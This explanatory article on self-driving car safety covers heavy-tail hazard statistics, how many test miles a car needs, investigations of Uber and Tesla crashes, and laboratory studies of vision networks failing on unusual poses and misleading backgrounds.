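Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each is tested for a billion miles, which he estimated to be about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The first car faces 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. It meets every type about ten times during the test, and with luck its engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. It also meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one is of a different type. Fixing them removes about 1 per cent of the types, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

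At the start, nobody could tell the two cars apart by their failure rates. The second car runs into a limit that Koopman calls a ceiling. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make such a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to notice that it had met something new and stay safe while unsure what to do.

It is an open question whether real roads resemble the second case, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide. By 2026 he was more confident, writing that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many edge cases to catch them all. He also linked a run of reported failures to the spread of driverless taxis into more cities. Those failures are weaker evidence of a heavy tail than they seem, because a growing fleet can have more incidents even as its failure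 rate per mile falls, and a new city would produce surprises even if the tail were light.

Koopman also writes that safety depends on engineers catching enough edge cases for people to accept the risk from the rest, not on cataloguing every one. He thinks catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it can be done at all.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A company cannot count the hazard types it has not met, but it can estimate how often they will turn up. The method is known as the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It gives the probability that the next hazard will be of a new type:

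chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of hazards seen)

This works because a hazard whose type appears only once in the company's log would have been new to someone who knew all the other entries. The share of such entries is therefore a fair guide to how often the next hazard will be of a new type.

In the example with 10,000 equally rare types, the log holds about 10,000 encounters after 100 million miles, and about 3,700 types appear in it exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is therefore 3,700 divided by 10,000, or 37 per cent, which matches the share of types still unseen. Since a hazard occurs every 10,000 miles on average, a new type should appear about every 27,000 miles.

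The estimate also distinguishes Koopman's two cars. After a billion miles, each car's log has about 1,000 surprises. In the first log, hardly any type of surprise appears only once, so the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is close to zero. In the second, about 990 types appear only once, which puts the chance at about 99 per cent. The company can make this estimate without knowing in advance how heavy the tail is.

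The estimate depends on how engineers group the incidents in their log. If they file a sofa, a deer and a loose wheel under "object in the road", few types will appear only once and the car will look nearly finished, but if they treat every incident as unique, it will never look finished. A sensible rule would be to group two incidents only when a single fix deals with both. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen types are, and it applies only while the car keeps driving on the same kinds of road.

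*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends also logging near misses and odd but harmless behaviour, then using the rate of surprises to decide whether a car is ready. If surprises still happen every hour in testing, they will probably happen about that often after launch.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock ask how far a car must drive without killing anyone before we can conclude from its record that it is at least as safe as a human driver. This question is simpler and can be answered without a list of hazards.

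If λ is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − λ, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)^n. Because λ is tiny, this is very nearly e^(−λn).

A clean record is convincing only if a car with the human death rate would have been unlikely to achieve it. For 95 per cent confidence, the chance that such a car would get through the test by luck must be no more than 5 per cent. Writing C for the confidence, that means setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n:

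miles needed = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so λ is 1.09 × 10^−8. With C at 0.95, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing by λ gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock get the same figure and calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12 and a half years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, and it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person died, the same reasoning would require about 435 million miles. Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more miles, because testers have to distinguish two rates that are close together. If the car's death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the car was safer. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, it would take 215 billion miles.

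Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so measuring an improvement in injury rates takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Those distances were enormous for Google's 55 test cars in 2016, but Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, more than either figure.

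An obvious objection to the figures given in years is that a larger fleet would need less time. In December 2025 the software researcher Derek Jones called one of them "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, while Kalra and Paddock had estimated 400 years for a test fleet. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked how to show that a car is safe before allowing it on the road in large numbers. A huge fleet can show this only by exposing the public to the risk first. Airliners have the same problem, since the good safety record of existing models does not prove that a new one will be as safe.

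Lorenzo Strigini, who works on software reliability at City St George's, University of London, had published a version of the argument with Bev Littlewood in 1993. They considered aircraft software that was supposed to cause no more than one accident per billion hours, and found that flying before certification added almost nothing to the evidence that it met this limit. On the same mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock cited neither this work nor a similar aerospace paper by Butler and Finelli.

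Strigini prefers a calculation that includes what engineers knew before the test. Suppose a new car will cause either 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles or 5, and it then drives 50 million miles without a death. If its engineers had good reason to think the dangerous version was only 10 per cent likely, the clean record cuts that probability to about 1 per cent. If they had thought the two versions equally likely, it falls only to about 10 per cent. The same miles therefore justify more confidence in a car that already had strong evidence behind it, from its design or from earlier tests. Kalra and Paddock's figure is too strict to require of every car, but it still applies to a company whose only evidence is its mileage.

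### When the software changes

The formula for clean miles works only if λ stays the same throughout the test. A software update may raise or lower it. Retraining a network to recognise overturned lorries may also make it slightly worse at spotting cyclists, and no one can tell from the miles driven before the update whether this has happened.

Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update may invalidate earlier experience, and suggests that updates may come weekly. On the strictest reading, each update resets the count of clean miles to zero. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would cover only 420,000 miles in a week, so completing 275 million miles between weekly updates would take about 65,000 cars driving nonstop.

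Using test miles as statistical proof of safety conflicts with the other purpose of test driving, which is to find faults and fix them. Each fix makes the car slightly different from the one that drove the earlier miles, so a company that wanted a clean proof would have to stop improving its software while it collected the evidence.

Miles driven before an update can still be useful evidence, however. If the update changes only how the car parks, its motorway record is still informative. Engineers can also check a new version against recorded situations that the old one handled correctly. Strigini reports that he and his colleagues have extended their calculations to allow for changes in a car or its use, and that strong claims remain hard to prove.

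Roads also change, and so does the human death rate that self-driving cars are compared with. In the United States, that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman adds that it varies greatly with conditions, which gives companies an incentive to choose a rate that makes their cars look good.

### Most differences do not matter

The huge number of combinations makes driving look harder than it is, because a car needs far fewer different behaviours than there are situations. It should brake for a stopped van whatever the van's colour or cargo. If only six of the 20 factors in the earlier example affect what the car should do, the 9.5 × 10^13 situations fall into at most 15,625 groups, and the correct action is the same for every situation in a group. Many groups will also share an action, because a car can do little except steer, brake, accelerate or wait.

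Software testers already reason like this. Kuhn and colleagues describe a program that admits employees to a building between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The day has 1,440 minutes, but the program should treat 4:00 a.m. and 7:03 a.m. identically, so one test can cover both. Testers then focus on the boundaries, 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., where programmers tend to make mistakes.

But they find those boundaries in the program's specification, and a neural network has no specification. Its behaviour may change at boundaries that have nothing to do with the correct action. Clothing colour should not affect whether a car brakes for a pedestrian, but it affected whether Koopman's system detected one. His 2018 slides show other such failures, in which software missed a person standing next to a lamp post or in front of a dark vehicle. A human can sort situations into groups that need the same response, but only tests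 can show whether the network responds the same way within each group.

Choosing those tests is still a research problem. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional methods could take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles, to check the full range of situations a car may meet. Feng Guo, a data scientist on the project, says a key question is which scenarios to put in the test.

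Human drivers are good evidence that a driver need not have seen every situation to drive safely. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and, in the example with 10,000 equally rare hazards, would meet about 60 of them. Yet Americans had only 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013, or roughly one every half a million miles. People can handle situations they haven't seen before because they can work out what is going on from things they already understand.

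Human drivers can also slow down when they do not understand what they see. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, with what looked like room to drive between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash stretched across the gap. He could not see the leash, but he avoided it without needing to recognise it. A car could use the same tactic, but only if its software detected that something was wrong.

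## Later crashes with the same pattern, from 2018

The Williston Tesla saved no image of the trailer, so investigators could not measure how much the bright sky contributed to the crash. Later crashes are better evidence because the cars kept fuller records and the conditions varied. Two of the fatal crashes happened in darkness, and one of the cars had lidar.

### Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds, never recognised

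On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving system on a Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

The road was dry and had street lighting. The car carried a roof lidar, eight radars and 11 cameras, and its log shows no sensor faults. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that log to list how the software classified the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go.

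| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
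| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its track history, meaning the positions where the system had already detected it, and from a goal assigned according to its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the track history and started again from the object's current position. A single position gives no speed or direction, so at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact the system predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was, although she was walking towards the car's lane. When a label lasted for another reading or two, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would, and neither prediction put her in front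 of the Volvo.

The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. The label might have helped, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk as long as it kept detecting the person and didn't change the label. A simpler program that ignored labels and extended the line through her last few positions would probably have predicted the collision seconds earlier.

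The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away, but then held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because they were worried the car would brake for false alarms. The operator received no alert during the delay.

Even after the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Its engineers had limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the software first detected the danger. The system therefore sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown.

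Uber was relying on the operator for emergencies like this one. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

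Two simulations suggest that modest changes could have prevented the crash. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo calculated that, if left on, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018, which kept an object's track history when the label changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. That version recognised her at 88 metres and braked in time. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefits.

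Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Engineers could have learned from those trips that people crossed there, but an engineer would still have had to change the rule that discarded a person's earlier positions.

### Delray Beach: a crossing trailer in the dark

The crash most like Williston happened at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm driveway without fully stopping and crossed US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 running Autopilot hit the side of the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, losing its roof. The 50-year-old driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the car gave no collision warning and neither the car nor the driver braked.

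The sky behind this trailer was not bright. Civil twilight, when there is enough natural light for ordinary outdoor activities, began four minutes after the crash, and the sun rose at 6:44. The junction had no street lighting. The trailer had amber side lights and reflective tape along its lower edge, which was 1.1 metres above the road.

The Delray Beach crash shows that a Tesla could drive under a crossing trailer even when the background was not bright. The camera may still not have had a clear view, because cameras also work less well in the dark.

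This time there was video, and Tesla gave more detail about what the car registered. It told the NTSB that the camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry as it crossed. As at Williston, automatic braking required matching detections from the camera and the radar, and there were none. Tesla added that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent recognition.

Tesla also said that it had not designed the warning and braking functions to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Mobileye had said much the same about its own technology after the Williston crash. By 2019 Tesla had replaced Mobileye's camera software with its own, so two different perception systems had failed in the same kind of crossing-path collision. The design limit they shared explains these failures better than a flaw specific to either system.

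The driver had little time to become complacent on this trip, because he switched on cruise control only 12.3 seconds before impact and automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla had shortened the permitted hands-off time since Williston, but at 69 mph the first warning still came after about 25 seconds, in which a car travels about 770 metres. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. It again named the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation as the probable cause.

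As at Williston, the NTSB also blamed Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot outside its operational design domain. This five-mile stretch of road had 34 side roads and driveways. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. The NTSB criticized NHTSA too, for declining to develop a way to check that manufacturers enforced these limits.

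Another Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer in time, but it does not describe what the car detected. The car was a 2023 Model Y, and Tesla had begun to phase out radar in mid-2021. If this car used only cameras, it cannot have failed to stop because a radar echo resembled an overhead sign.

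### The overturned lorry in Taiwan

Traffic-camera footage from 1 June 2020 shows a Tesla Model 3 driving into a lorry that lay on its side across a motorway near Chiayi, Taiwan. The car hit the white roof of the cargo box in daylight. A puff of what looks like tyre smoke appears just before impact, which suggests that the car or the driver braked late. According to press reports, the driver was not seriously hurt and told police that Autopilot was on.

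People often cite this crash as a second Williston because it also involved a large white surface, but there is no public log of what the sensors registered and no confirmation that Autopilot was engaged. The footage is consistent with several explanations. The camera may have failed to recognise the roof of a lorry, a view that few training images would include. The software may have discounted the lorry because it was stationary, or the white roof may have blended into its surroundings.

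### Parked emergency vehicles

Teslas have also hit fire engines, police cars and other vehicles stopped at the scene of an earlier incident. NHTSA began investigating these crashes in August 2021. By June 2022 it had identified 16, which killed one person and injured 15, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). All 16 took place on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for.

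The cars usually detected something ahead. In most of the crashes, the collision warning sounded just before impact, and automatic braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 70 mph, a car travels 250 metres in that time, which is more than enough distance to stop.

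One likely reason for the delay is that radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects. A car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a parked fire engine at the same relative speed as every bridge, sign and barrier post ahead. It approaches a vehicle moving at 25 metres per second in the same direction at only five metres per second, which distinguishes that vehicle from the background. Software that discards everything closing at the car's own speed will therefore discard the fire engine unless another sensor confirms it.

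NHTSA did not establish that this weakness caused the 16 crashes. The late warnings would be expected if the software had discounted a stationary object until the last moment, but a camera that was slow to recognise the vehicle could also have produced them. Emergency scenes look unusual, with vehicles parked at an angle and lights flashing in the dark. Tesla had sent out software updates to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, and NHTSA asked for details of them.

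The drivers' behaviour is better documented. Data from 11 of the crashes show that every driver had their hands on the wheel before impact, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before it. Nine of the 11 received no reminder to pay attention before the last minute of the drive, and four of those nine received none at all after they last switched Autopilot on. The drivers met the monitoring system's requirements without watching the road closely enough to react.

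NHTSA later widened its review to 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were inadequate, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was not engaged. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19.

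These numbers cannot be used to calculate a crash rate, because they do not include every crash or the distance driven. Tesla mostly learned of a crash through the car's data link when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States. The figures also exclude times when the software missed an obstacle and the driver braked.

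The investigation ended with a safety recall of about 2 million cars in December 2023. The remedy added more prominent warnings and stricter controls on using automatic steering to keep drivers attentive, but it did not change how the cars detected parked vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but carried out the recall, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In April 2024, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

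In a similar crash on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed his account from the car's data. Full Self-Driving is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, which also steers and turns on city streets, but it is still Level 2.

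### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility is the closest official test of Tesla's original explanation for Williston. The agency opened it on 17 October 2024, initially covering about 2.4 million cars, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024).

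Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone to detect what is on the road. When Tesla began removing radar from the system in 2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. Choosing how sensitive to make this software is a version of the braking-threshold problem, because a very sensitive setting would hand control back to the driver every time the sun is low. The software also has to distinguish an empty road from one where glare hides the traffic, and the two may look much the same in a camera image.

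NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the system either lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it.

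Tesla began working on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the agency suspects there were more.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, in which it studies a suspected defect in depth and may then seek a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars, and the agency is examining six more incidents. In July it sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of using cameras alone. In another, the agency asks why a 2024 update changed the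 poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also asks what Tesla gave up to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed detections. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. In October the case was still at the engineering analysis stage, and by early December there was no news of a safety recall or a decision to close it.

These findings make Tesla's 2016 explanation more believable by showing that light can make a camera-based system lose a vehicle directly ahead. They also weaken one small piece of evidence against it, that the Williston car logged no camera fault before the impact. Later Teslas often failed to detect that their view was impaired, so the lack of a fault message from a much older system means little.

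But glare and dust degrade much of the picture, whereas Tesla claimed that in the Williston crash one pale object had blended into a pale background. The newer cars also had no backup radar.

### Which part failed

The table sorts the crashes by the three kinds of failure described at the start: the system misses an object, misjudges it, or chooses the wrong action. It also separates engineers' decisions from what a network may have failed to learn.

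| Crash | Where the process failed | Design decisions | Possible failures of learning | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Missed the trailer | No braking for crossing traffic; both sensors had to agree | Camera trained on rear views | Driver inattentive |
| Tempe, 2018 | Misjudged the pedestrian, then delayed braking | Discarded track history; no allowance for jaywalkers; action suppression | Unstable labels | Operator looking down |
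| Delray Beach, 2019 | Did not track the trailer consistently | As at Williston | Unfamiliar shape or darkness | Driver inattentive |
| Taiwan, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Emergency vehicles, 2018–2022 | Reacted too late | Probably discounted stationary objects | Unfamiliar scenes | Hands on wheel, no reaction |
| Poor visibility, from 2023 | Lost or missed vehicles; did not recognise its own poor view | Cameras alone; weak or late alerts | Too few examples of glare, fog or dust | Drivers warned late or not at all |

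The design decisions are the best documented part of the table. Engineers could have written down most of them before the crash, and sometimes did. More training images would not have stopped Uber's software from discarding track histories or made an emergency brake respond to traffic it was not designed to handle. Within months, Uber removed the faults exposed at Tempe by changing a few rules, though it then tested at no more than 25 mph, where false braking is less dangerous.

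These crashes are therefore weaker evidence for the long tail than their fame suggests. Like the crossing lorry at Williston, police cars stopped on highways, pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and low sun are everyday hazards that the training data or the specification had neglected. The crashes also involved only driver-assistance cars with few sensors and one early test vehicle, so they cannot show how often a modern driverless taxi meets something truly new.

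Inattention explains why drivers didn't correct the software's mistakes, but not why the software made them. When an attentive driver brakes for a crossing lorry, there is no crash for NHTSA to record, so the software may miss far more of these hazards than appear in the crash records.

Failures of learning are the hardest to establish from a crash. The system may have kept changing its label for Herzberg because of the bicycle beside her, her distance from the car or the angle from which the lidar detected her, and the log isn't enough to tell which. At Delray Beach, the effects of darkness and the trailer's shape are also hard to separate. In a laboratory test, researchers can keep the object the same and change only its pose, background or lighting.

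## Laboratory tests of recognition in unfamiliar poses, backgrounds and weather

A network can miss a familiar object because the image holds too little information, as when fog hides a car, or because the network relies on the wrong parts of an image that holds enough. Researchers can distinguish these causes by showing people the same picture. If people still recognise the object, the image held enough information.

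### Turning a school bus over

The best-known experiment on pose used 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire engine. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered pictures of each object and tested Inception-v3 on them. Inception-v3 is a Google network trained on 1.2 million labelled images from ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

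The researchers first checked that the network could recognise the computer models. They showed it each one upright from 36 ordinary viewpoints, and it named 83 per cent correctly, compared with 77 per cent on real photographs. A program then posed each object at random, turning it by any angle about all three axes and placing it anywhere in the camera's view, near or far. For the median object, the network named 3.09 per cent of these pictures correctly, which is the source of the widely repeated figure of 97 per cent misclassified.

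That figure is a share of all possible poses, not an error rate for traffic. Random rotation makes an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, and many of the random positions put the object much further away than the ordinary views did. The network also had to pick one label out of 1,000. A car that mistakes a school bus for a dustcart will still brake for it, but many of the mistakes were much stranger. Across the 30 objects, the wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 categories.

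Small rotations are more relevant to driving. The researchers started from poses that the network had got right and changed one angle at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of turn. A vehicle on a 14 per cent gradient is tilted by 8 degrees. But the starting poses came from the random set, so some of them may already have been close to poses that the network would get wrong.

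Lighting seemed to matter little, with accuracy typically differing by 2.3 percentage points between the best and worst of three light levels. This is weak evidence, because accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified over 99 per cent of a sample of pictures that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of images, got 75.5 per cent wrong. One likely cause is that training photographs usually show buses upright and from the front or side.

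If so, adding pictures of odd poses to the training data should help. The researchers tried this with AlexNet, an older network. Its error rate on random poses of the 30 objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from the same categories it fell only from 99.8 to 89.2 per cent. The network had mostly learned about those 30 computer models. That isn't surprising, because it's hard to learn what buses in general look like upside down from one model of a bus.

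Pose affects detection in real traffic too. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, tested three detectors on 36,000 street images from Boston and Singapore. An object's angle to the camera affected all three in much the same way. Earlier studies they review found that objects facing the camera were easier to detect than objects seen from the side, which is the view a camera has of a crossing lorry.

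### Newer networks and odd angles

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and vision networks on pictures of 51 objects, upright and rotated, with a choice of two labels for each picture. People with unlimited time chose correctly for 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects. Five leading networks were almost perfect on upright objects, but the best scored 70.1 per cent on rotated ones, where guessing would score 50. By 2024, however, at least one large model could name rotated objects about as well as people.

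The test was somewhat biased against networks, because the researchers had picked nearly half of the rotated pictures from those that another network, EfficientNet, got wrong. On the other rotated pictures, the best of the five networks scored 82 per cent and people scored nearly 100. EfficientNet had failed on only 14.5 per cent of random poses, compared with 97 per cent for Inception-v3. The two experiments used different objects, so improvements in networks may not explain the whole difference.

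Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Most of them did much worse on rotated objects, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent.

People needed time to recognise rotated objects well. When they saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the networks. With no time limit, they took two seconds on average, including the time to read the labels and press a key. A car at 100 km/h travels about 55 metres in that time.

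A driving system also has to know which way a vehicle is pointing to predict where it will go, and large models are worse at judging orientation than at naming objects. *Every9D-22M* (2026) reports that the best existing general-purpose model judged orientation to within 30 degrees for fewer than half of a set of everyday objects. It also reports that models that had learned from a wider range of viewpoints did considerably worse on ImageNet3D, a standard dataset, because its pictures cluster around eye level and models can score well by guessing the angle a photographer would choose. Road vehicles are nearly always upright, so their orientation should be easier to judge than that of the everyday objects.

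Models also have trouble recognising a whole scene from a new position. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL-235B identified 90 per cent of scenes from the original viewpoint but 19 per cent from a different one. Guessing would score 25 per cent. People scored 100 and 82 per cent respectively. None of the 14 open models scored above 31 per cent from the new viewpoint, whatever its size, but the best score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was 75 per cent.

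The weakness seems to come largely from learning from single photographs. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested whether VGGT, a network trained on several views of the same scenes, could spot which of several pictures showed a different object. VGGT scored 83.0 per cent on a normalised scale, compared with 78.9 for people and 28.5 for the single-image network it uses as its first stage. A moving car with several cameras records many views of what it passes, so developers of driving systems have plenty of suitable training data.

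Some views don't show enough for any recogniser to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting seen edge-on, where the picture isn't visible.

### Why networks learn the wrong feature

Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature belongs to the object. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is unreliable elsewhere.

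Suppose a network is trained to distinguish pickups from saloon cars. In its training photographs, 95 per cent of the pickups are on country roads and 95 per cent of the saloons are in cities. The vehicle's shape is right only 90 per cent of the time, because many of the vehicles are small or blurred. For a pickup in a city, the background favours "saloon" by 19 to 1, while the shape favours "pickup" by 9 to 1. If the network weighs these clues as the training data justify, it gives "pickup" a probability of 9 ÷ (9 + 19), or 32 per cent, and answers "saloon".

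This is the best possible answer on the training distribution. Only testing the network on city pickups, which make up 1 in 20 pickups in the data, would reveal the problem. Adding more photographs with the same mix would not change the odds.

Colour can work in the same way. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network called VGG16 relied mainly on yellow to recognise school buses, but more on edges to recognise minivans. Swapping the colour channels of ImageNet photographs leaves every outline in place, yet at least three quarters of the images in each of 80 categories lost their correct label.

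Earlier research had shown that a network may label a photograph correctly from the background alone, with the object removed, so Alcorn and colleagues rendered their buses against a plain background. Other researchers reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet were biased towards texture rather than shape.

### Cars pasted into the wrong place

UrbanCars is a set of test pictures built to make these clues conflict. Its creators pasted cars onto city or country backgrounds and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. A model must decide whether each car is a city type, such as a saloon, or a country type, such as a pickup. Car type, background and added object combine in eight ways, and the main score is the model's accuracy on the combination it handles worst.

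*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports results of this test for 194 vision-language models. Three of the models scored between 83 and 85 per cent on ImageNet, but 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent on their worst combinations of car and surroundings in UrbanCars. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the last model was systematically giving the answer that the surroundings suggested.

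Larger models did no better on UrbanCars. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. But UrbanCars scores rose in 12 of the comparisons and fell in 13, so it is more likely that size made no difference than that it did harm.

The choice of training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7 per cent, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1 per cent. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Confusing a pickup with a saloon would rarely cause a crash.

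A stricter test for driving is whether a detector finds a car at all. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) placed pairs of cars in 1,200 artificial street scenes. They controlled each car's type, colour, angle and position, and used an image generator to fill in the surroundings. They made nine versions of each scene to separate persistent errors from chance errors in a single image.

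In one scene beside a lake, a detector labelled a black sports car, partly hidden behind a green SUV, as a boat. Either changing the car's colour or hiding less of it corrected the mistake. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023), a small orange car was labelled as a truck or a bus, but the same car in black was labelled as a car. Often only one detector made these errors. For some scenes, one detector was wrong every time while another was always right.

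Of the five detectors Boreiko and colleagues compared, YOLOv5x6 had the best average score on ordinary photographs but was not the safest. On the artificial scenes, its average probability of missing a car was 31.5 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for a detector with a lower score on ordinary photographs. The researchers checked their method against pasted photographs of real cars and found that hiding part of a car had much the same effect in these as in the artificial scenes. They could not make the same check for colour or background, and some of the pictures were only 170 pixels across.

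A good recogniser has to learn when the background is relevant, which is harder than learning to ignore it. The software that mistook cyclists printed on a van for real ones had recognised their shapes correctly, but it missed the context, a flat panel on the back of a vehicle.

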